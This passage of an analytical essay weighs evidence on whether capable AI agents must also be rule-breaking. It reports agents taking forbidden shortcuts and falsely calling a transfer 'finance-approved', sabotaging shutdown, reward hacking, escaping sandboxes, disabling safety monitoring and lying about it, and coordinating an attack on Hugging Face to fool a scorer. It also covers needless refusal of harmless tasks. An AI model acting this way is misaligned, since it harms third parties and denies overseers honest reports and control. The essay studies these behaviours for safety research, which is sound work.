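When the official procedure worked, agents finished 98.9% of runs, nearly always by following it, so keeping to the rules made them hardly any less useful. When it was blocked, agents that obeyed the rules usually left the job unfinished. In one pair of runs, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were both 500 credits short after trying the official steps. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that Finance would reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported that it needed Finance's approval and stopped. The company developing a treatment for a billion people would face the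 same choice whenever a health ministry refused an import, so how much less useful an obedient agent is depends on how often legitimate ways of doing the job are blocked.

The agents rarely took shortcuts because they did not know the rules. The researchers had AI models review all 86 cases. The review supported classifying 83 as shortcuts taken to finish the job, and the other three looked like scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules before taking the shortcut. Some agents also gave false reports. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

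Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which is reassuring, but their true rates could still be as high as about 1.8%. If a company ran 10,000 such jobs a day, an agent with a true rate of 1% would take about 100 shortcuts daily.

A small follow-up suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour with simple changes. The researchers tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, again blocking the official procedure. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the agents to report obstacles, stating the rule more specifically, and giving them an official way to report that they were stuck. With the official reporting option, 14 of the 18 runs ended with an accepted report. The original job still isn't done in those runs, but the person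 in charge learns why. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded better than Gemini 3 Flash, although nine runs per model in each condition are too few to measure the difference well.

The jobs were short simulations with nothing real at stake, and agents may behave better when they suspect a test. The researchers found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, but an agent might suspect a test without writing anything about it.

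According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested in a follow-up analysis that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this sabotage. An agent told to finish a set of problems may not realise that a shutdown instruction takes priority. The theorems on power-seeking and shutdown concern agents that understand the choice and still prefer to keep running, so a high rate of sabotage supports them only if the agents knew what people wanted.

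### Stronger models and longer tasks

The more capable of the ten models in *Instrumental Choices* did not take more shortcuts, although that would be expected if usefulness and danger rise together. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the most capable, took none. Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in 16.7% of runs, almost the same rate as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash at 17.3%. The company that trained a model seems to have mattered more than the model's ability, though ten models are too few to be sure.

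Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, studied a different kind of failure, in which an agent helps a user do something harmful. They wrote 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones for agents with a set of 53 simulated tools. The harmful tasks varied in how many steps they needed and how well the user disguised the purpose. Since an agent can avoid all harm by refusing everything, the researchers also counted refusals of harmless tasks, which is a simple measure of usefulness cost:

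| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 19.0% |

Size has no consistent effect here either. The larger Gemini model refused fewer harmful tasks than the smaller one, the two GPT-5 models were about equal, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused far more than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B-Instruct also avoided the trade-off between caution and usefulness, refusing three-quarters of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. There were only 60 harmless tasks, however, so its true rate of needless refusals could be as high as 5%.

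The comparison between the two large Qwen models is better evidence for the training form of the claim. They are the same size, but the Thinking version was also trained to work through problems at length, and it refused only 27.2% of the harmful tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that training for complex planning may have damaged the model's earlier safety training. That is plausible, but they did not train the models themselves, so they could not rule out other differences between the two versions. If their explanation is right, more safety training after the planning training might restore the refusals.

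Disguising a task's purpose made the agents less cautious, but lengthening the task did not steadily do so. Some agents refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and attribute it to the agents' inability to plan the longest tasks, which led to failures that looked like refusals. Safety that depends on this inability would disappear as the models improved.

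Refusals rose sharply when the researchers gave agents the correct tool for each step instead of letting them choose, from 27.2% to 70.1% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Ma and colleagues infer that planning interferes with judging harm, but the correct sequence of tools may instead have made the harmful purpose more obvious. When the researchers asked the agents beforehand whether the harmful tasks might be harmful, they put the probability above 99%, so they could recognise the harm. Asking this question separately, as Drexler's critics and Bengio's guardrail would, could therefore stop many tasks that an agent would otherwise carry out.

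Cheating also complicates the measurement of ability. METR (June 2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. A researcher who wanted to plot misbehaviour against ability would first have to choose between two figures that differ by a factor of about 24.

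*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Supporters of the inseparability claim would expect this increase. However, completing an attack requires both the willingness to try it and the skill to succeed, so the higher figure might come from greater skill alone. The two models may also differ in how OpenAI trained them.

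### Rewarding the step instead of the result

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) developed and tested an idea much like the hourly reviews suggested in the 2023 exchange about wanting. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", meaning that training is short-sighted but the overseer who gives the rewards looks ahead.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step *t* learns to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, often with less weight on the later ones:

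*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + *r*(*t* + 2) + …

With MONA, it learns to maximise only

*r*_now(*t*) + *r*_approval(*t*).

Here *r*_now is the reward for the action's immediate result, and *r*_approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only plans that make sense to the overseer.

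The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. For example, suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. One reward depends on whether the tests are correct, and the other on how many of them the program passes. With invented scores, the agent's choice of tests might look like this:

| Tests it writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total in ordinary training | Total for this step with MONA |
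| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy, whereas MONA favours thorough tests even if the overseer does not know that the agent could exploit trivial ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and trained it ten times with each method. They first told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on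 a separate set of good tests.

Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner on the podcast AXRP, doubted that MONA alone explained the agent's good tests. If trivial and thorough tests are equally correct and earn the same reward, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either, and the agent may continue with whatever it tended to write before. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that a human overseer would also find ten identical tests strange. The researchers had not tried a grader that scored only correctness. A bias toward thorough tests in the grader may explain why the MONA agent wrote good tests, but it can't explain the difference between the two agents, because both had the same grader.

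The second environment involved loan applications. The agent first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

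0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost none. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, but the ordinary agent's fell sharply because it had learned to describe the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

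In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid what it was doing. This suggests that the monitor had not taught it to hide. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it learned a less direct way to use it during training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box, after which a camera ends the game. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. In the version with a neural network, the ordinary agent ended up blocking the camera 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When the researchers started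 with an agent that always cheated, training with MONA stopped the cheating.

These results weaken the training form of the claim. Each environment rewarded cheating, and changing only how the rewards affected training prevented it. But the coding and loan tasks had just two steps, and the longer task took place on a toy grid. Supporters of the claim are concerned with months-long projects with unexpected obstacles.

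### What the safer agent loses

In all three environments, the extra reward from ordinary training came from behaviour the designers did not want. The MONA agent lost nothing of value by avoiding this behaviour, and in the coding task avoiding it made the agent more useful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the harder case, in which the best plan is good but the overseer doesn't understand it.

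Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's "Move 37" as an example. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program made a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who judged each move by whether it looked sensible would have discouraged it. In the treatment project, such an overseer might reject an unfamiliar drug that would have worked.

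MONA can still do better than the people who oversee it. Suppose the approval accurately estimates how well a human expert would do if they took over after the agent's action. The agent then chooses the action that leaves the expert in the best position, and the researchers prove that in every state *s*

*V*_MONA(*s*) ≥ *V*_expert(*s*),

where *V* is the total reward each can expect from that point. The agent can outperform the expert because it may find a better next step than the expert would have thought of. But the result requires accurate estimates, and if no expert can treat a billion people, estimates of how well one would do are not much of a guide.

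In Camera Dropbox, agents could still learn the task without cheating when the researchers added random errors to the approval, but with large errors the agents had to learn from rewards further into the future. Looking further ahead generally improved performance but also made cheating more likely. The agent did the job honestly within a range of settings, but that range was easy to find only because the researchers already knew what the cheating looked like.

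Basing approval on actual results could make it more accurate, but it can also undo the protection. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the grader with a fixed copy of the model, which read each summary and made the loan decision. A summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality. Bengio's consequence-invariant training avoids using results for a similar reason, but it is stricter than MONA, which still allows rewards for an action's immediate result.

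In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried a more realistic source of approval. The original agent received approval computed from a perfect solution to the game, which nobody would have for a real project. Heath instead trained simple statistical models to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the reward. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

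The experiment is weak evidence of a large loss of usefulness, because Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that can barely push a box is also unlikely to learn to block a camera, so its apparent safety may be inability, as with the longest tasks that Ma and colleagues set. Longer training could make Heath's agent competent or bring back the cheating.

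MONA offers much less protection when a single action is enough to cheat. In the coding task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can detect such tricks more easily than ones spread over many steps, provided each step is small enough to judge. The shortened drug trial shows how hard that may be. A MONA agent would have no incentive to end the trial early to make the application look better a year later. But if ending it early seemed sensible to the overseer at the time, the agent would earn approval for it, and patients would still suffer the liver injuries.

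Richard Ngo made a related objection in 2020. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and a person approves it after imagining how the rest might turn out. If the person imagines a bestseller and overlooks that it would be propaganda, training rewards the AI for starting a harmful plan. This can happen even if the agent doesn't care about future rewards, because the overseer's approval depends on the future they imagine. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate its overseer's judgement, but it removes the incentive to prepare that manipulation many steps in advance.

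The MONA paper does not recommend the method for today's systems, because it considers monitoring and correcting mistakes still good enough and says MONA may reduce performance. This fits the competition form of the claim. Developers have little reason to accept a loss of performance now for protection they expect to need later, and a rival may not accept it even then. However, companies already do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, so the method would not be entirely new to them.

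A guard that checks an agent's actions from outside may reduce the agent's usefulness less. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a guard cut the average success rate of attacks on agents from 39.7% to 7.1% across four sets of tests. In the one set that also measured performance on harmless tasks, the score stayed at 68%. The agent itself was unchanged, so this is evidence that people can contain unwanted behaviour, but not that they can remove it.

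### Correlation and necessity

If stronger models did take more shortcuts, that would be a good reason to expect the next model to take even more. It would not prove that ability requires shortcuts, because outcome-based training might cause both. Farquhar and colleagues came closest to separating ability from shortcuts by training the same starting model in different ways, but they used much easier tasks than the ones that worry supporters of the claim.

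A claim of necessity is easier to refute than to prove, since one clear counterexample is enough. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished routine computing jobs without taking shortcuts, so such jobs evidently don't require an agent that breaks rules. But supporters of the inseparability claim already accept that AI can do simpler work safely. A convincing counterexample would be an AI that could safely do something like run the treatment project.

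GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts, but it did find the forbidden transfer of credits and chose not to make it, like Yudkowsky's imagined system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. This counts against the training form of the argument, which holds that useful agents must be unwilling to accept a refusal. The same-cognition form concerns whether the agent can find the harmful plan, so GPT-5.5's decision not to carry it out is no evidence either way. Disguised requests like those used by Ma and colleagues are a better test. GPT-5 refused more of their harmful tasks than any other model they tested, but it still failed to refuse 22% of them.

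Failed attempts to build a safe and useful agent are weak evidence too, because the method may be at fault. The original MONA agent learned the job of moving the boxes almost perfectly, but someone who saw only Heath's agent might conclude that training an agent not to block the camera stops it from learning that job.

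## What long-running agents have done in use

The experiments mostly used short tasks with no real consequences. By 2026, however, OpenAI was running agents for days at a time, and that summer it published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. In both July and August, it named persistence, the trait that made the agents useful, as part of the cause.

### An agent that kept trying

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was a general-purpose one designed to work alone for very long periods, unlike AlphaProof, which can only take steps in a proof. OpenAI also tried it on other jobs.

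OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) blocked earlier models, they stopped and went back to the user. A new long-running model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

One of the model's jobs was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significantly better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To post there, it spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox, where earlier models had given up.

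OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The model's discovery was valuable, but an agent that posted it on Slack and stopped would have been just as useful to OpenAI, so the job didn't require breaking the rules. The case is better evidence for the training form of the inseparability claim, because a model built to persist with hard problems also kept going when it met a barrier.

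In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that each step in a series can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to a result nobody would approve, which is also the difficulty with the shortened drug trial.

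OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model further, made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the severity was low partly because the command happened to time out.

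OpenAI reported that it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring limited access. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt users less, so they made the model somewhat less useful, but OpenAI did not say by how much.

OpenAI's general conclusion was that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Some of this is just arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in any given hour. The chance that it breaks one at least once in *T* hours is

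1 − 0.999^*T*,

which is 0.1% for a one-hour run and about 9.5% for a 100-hour run. But 100 separate one-hour jobs carry the same total risk, so this agent is no more dangerous per hour of work than one that does short jobs. The training form of the claim needs the hourly risk to rise as agents get better at long tasks. OpenAI's comparison with its earlier models suggests that it did rise, since they gave up where the new one broke out, but OpenAI published no rates for either.

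### Remembering instructions

One of OpenAI's changes counts against the inseparability claim. Its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer.

Customers want an agent that remembers what they asked for, so this was a gain in ability that also made the agent safer. It suggests that some of what looked like stubbornness was forgetfulness. Supporters could answer that they only said planning was dangerous, not every new ability, and the model could still plan as well as before. That is fair, but it means people cannot assume that an agent will become more dangerous just because it gets better at long jobs.

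OpenAI's report describes the finding in two sentences, with no figures and no description of the training. Better memory also helps only if the agent would have obeyed the instruction it forgot. It would not have helped with the security scanner, because the model knew, and wrote, that it was getting around a restriction.

An agent can also remember an instruction and apply it badly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, an OpenAI employee asked an agent on 3 October to create evaluation tasks and told it not to send any messages about the work. The agent took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, an agent migrating a program removed a monitoring system and told the user that it had not.

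Both agents were doing ordinary coding jobs inside OpenAI. Neither job seems to have required less monitoring, so the incidents are weak evidence that useful work and escaping oversight go together. They are more worrying as evidence about training, because the second agent lied to a person about a safeguard. IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that nobody outside OpenAI was affected and that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

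### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July, the day it published its report on the long-running model, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and alone.

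Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

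In its technical report, OpenAI discusses the agents' refusal to give up under the heading "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official procedure had a similar but milder effect.

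Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. An agent that works longer has more chances to come across the board, so this does not by itself show that the agents became more reckless. But OpenAI also found that they often turned to more forbidden methods as they kept working, which is harder to explain by opportunity alone.

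Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already worked out the secret code by a shortcut. They had read about the test online and believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found a code that would have passed, and that all this work did not improve their scores. It also didn't help OpenAI, which wanted to measure what its models could do. An agent given an impossible task would have been most useful by saying that it was impossible.

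The incident therefore fits the inseparability claim less well than it first appears. Persistence helped disprove a conjecture in one case but only caused damage in the other. The incident does fit Paul Christiano's suggestion that training might lead a system to want reward itself, since the agents went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer that they had inferred from a paper and that did not exist.

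Their other goals were surprisingly easy to change. One agent stopped because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and resumed. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers.

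Christiano had found it reassuring that someone could give a model a new goal just by asking, but at Hugging Face the request often came from another agent. Being easy to redirect makes an agent safer only if it can tell who is authorised to redirect it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. These agents had much the same abilities and information as the ones that joined, so better planning does not explain why the others took part.

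### Shah's prediction

In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to expect models to misbehave in limited ways. Developers reward models for tasks that last "a week or a month at most". If the rewards are flawed, a model should learn to cheat in whatever way gets it a high score by the end of that period. Taking over the world would help a model only if it had much longer-term and more ambitious goals. Shah thought it plausible that short-term cheating would develop into such goals, but he did not expect it by default. He gave the interview in December 2025, so he had not seen any of these incidents when he made the prediction.

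The prediction has mostly been correct. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test they were taking that week. Investigators found that whenever the agents discussed tampering with their records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The essay puts this incident in the first category.

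But a short-term goal was enough to produce the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The agents collected passwords, computing resources and access to other systems, and some stopped thinking about their own tasks to gather things that might be useful to the group. This is consistent with Shah's comment in the interview that most such intermediate goals are a good idea whatever an AI is trying to do. His argument suggests that a badly trained agent is likely to have limited ambitions, but it doesn't show that the damage would be similarly limited. The intruders' lack of long-term plans made little difference to the harm they did to Hugging Face.

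Some behaviour fits the prediction less well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. But some of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the secret code, and the agents recruiting them pointed out that they had nothing to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams on some tasks. A habit of helping teammates explains the sacrifices at least as well as an ambitious long-term goal would.

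There is also little sign that the project could sustain itself. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, although agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network for several more days.

Shah's argument depends on how long developers' training tasks last. OpenAI says its agents may work for weeks, but that does not mean it rewards them for results weeks away. If developers start to reward agents for results months or years later, then by the same argument we should expect the agents to have longer-term goals. The company developing a treatment for a billion people would have a reason to want that kind of training, because its target is five years off.

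### A flaw in planning or in training

Scientific American asked several outside experts what had gone wrong. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said the incident showed "the problem of misspecified goals". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said companies had run tests like this for years, and the difference now was that the models were more capable.

They could both be right. OpenAI recalls an agent from a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Its goal was misspecified too, but it could only control a boat in a game. Agents with a similar flaw and the ability to break into computers caused a security incident at another company. Greater ability made an old problem more dangerous, but that is a weaker claim than saying the ability cannot exist without the problem.

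OpenAI found a good deal of evidence that its training had made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another task, the provided tools could not do what the instructions required. The agent gained access it was not supposed to have, used it to do the job and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

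Some of these tasks were broken by accident, because OpenAI's training runs are so large that it has trouble making sure every task can be solved as intended. The agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool or an internet connection did not work. This is very close to what the training form of the claim predicts. The agents earned the same reward for getting around a fault as for getting around a restriction, and they learned to do both.

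But the agents' general abilities were presumably also improving during the run, so it is unclear whether the rewards or the abilities caused the rise in probing. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a run without the flawed rewards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, guesses that OpenAI is relying more heavily on reinforcement learning for long tasks and that this is causing much more misalignment. His guess is consistent with OpenAI's findings, but he made it from outside the company.

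It is easy to see why a test that rewards only passing would discourage an agent from stopping. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Let *h* be the chance that honest work will pass, *c* the chance that a forbidden method will pass, and *r* the reward for stopping to report that the task looks impossible. An agent that maximises its expected reward will work honestly on a task that can be solved, and stop on one that can't, only if

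*c* < *r* < *h*,

where *h* is its chance on the solvable task. If *r* is 0, any forbidden method with some chance of success is better than stopping.

Raising *r* makes the agent give up on more of the hard problems it might have solved. If *r* is 0.1, the agent will stop on an impossible task unless it has more than a 10% chance of getting away with cheating. But it will also give up on every problem it has less than a 10% chance of solving honestly, which might well have included the Erdős conjecture. To keep it working on a problem with a 1-in-1,000 chance, *r* has to be below 0.001, and to keep it from cheating, its chance of getting away with it has to be lower still. On this simple model, people who want harder problems solved have to be better at catching cheats.

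OpenAI plans to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken only when the report is correct. This removes most of the incentive to give up on hard problems, but the graders have to know which tasks are broken. For the 198 unsolved tasks, OpenAI could say only that none of its models had solved them. It is also expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These would lower *c* without discouraging honest work, so they are the more promising change. But OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes want an intelligent agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

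After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. Adding the standing instructions and scaffold from ChatGPT, without retraining the model, could reduce the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100. The model's ability to plan therefore cannot have made the attacks inevitable.

OpenAI does not report how many of the legitimate tasks the model solved under each set of conditions, which we would also need to know to weigh this result against the competition form. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs very many agents. A single agent started the main message board, and hundreds of others then joined it.

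The result does not affect the same-cognition form of the claim. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards in the test to learn what attacks its models could find, and the models found several that nobody had known about. A better-behaved agent with the same skill could find them too. Its good behaviour would protect Hugging Face only until somebody persuaded or retrained it to use them.

### Incidents without a total

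Incident reports leave out the runs in which nothing happened. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably a few per cent of them. OpenAI gives no total number of runs for the long-running model, so readers can't tell whether it broke out of its sandbox in one run in 50, which would make it almost unusable, or one in 50,000, which might be tolerable.

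Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from one developer, OpenAI. IANS mentions similar disclosures by Anthropic, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. But companies choose how closely to monitor their agents and how much to publish. A company that monitored its agents less would have fewer incidents to report, so comparing companies by the number they disclose would penalise those that monitor most closely.

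The Hugging Face incident is an especially poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had assigned the agents to break into software. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. An agent that schedules deliveries for the treatment project would rarely face such conditions. But health ministries do sometimes make a legitimate task impossible, and the GitHub and October cases happened during work unrelated to hacking.

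The independent investigation gives the best available account of what the agents were trying to do, but it has limits of its own. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without explanation. They could not question the main model, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

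### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI responded to these problems by slowing down, which is relevant to the competition form of the claim. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and postponed its largest planned training run. It said these steps significantly set back its research.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents searching federal websites over the summer did more than people had asked them to. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

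In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget says the model had reportedly been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has published much less about this decision than about the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to tell whether Astra was also more useful than the model it would have replaced. If it was, OpenAI gave up some usefulness for safety while its rivals were still selling agents.

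The pauses are evidence against a strong version of the competition form of the argument, in which no company can hold back. They are weaker evidence about what companies will do over several years. The pauses followed public embarrassment and pressure from lawmakers, at a time when the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the industry to slow down. President Trump, meanwhile, said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI also had other agents to sell. The two models that interfered with OpenAI's monitoring in October, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were already available to the public.
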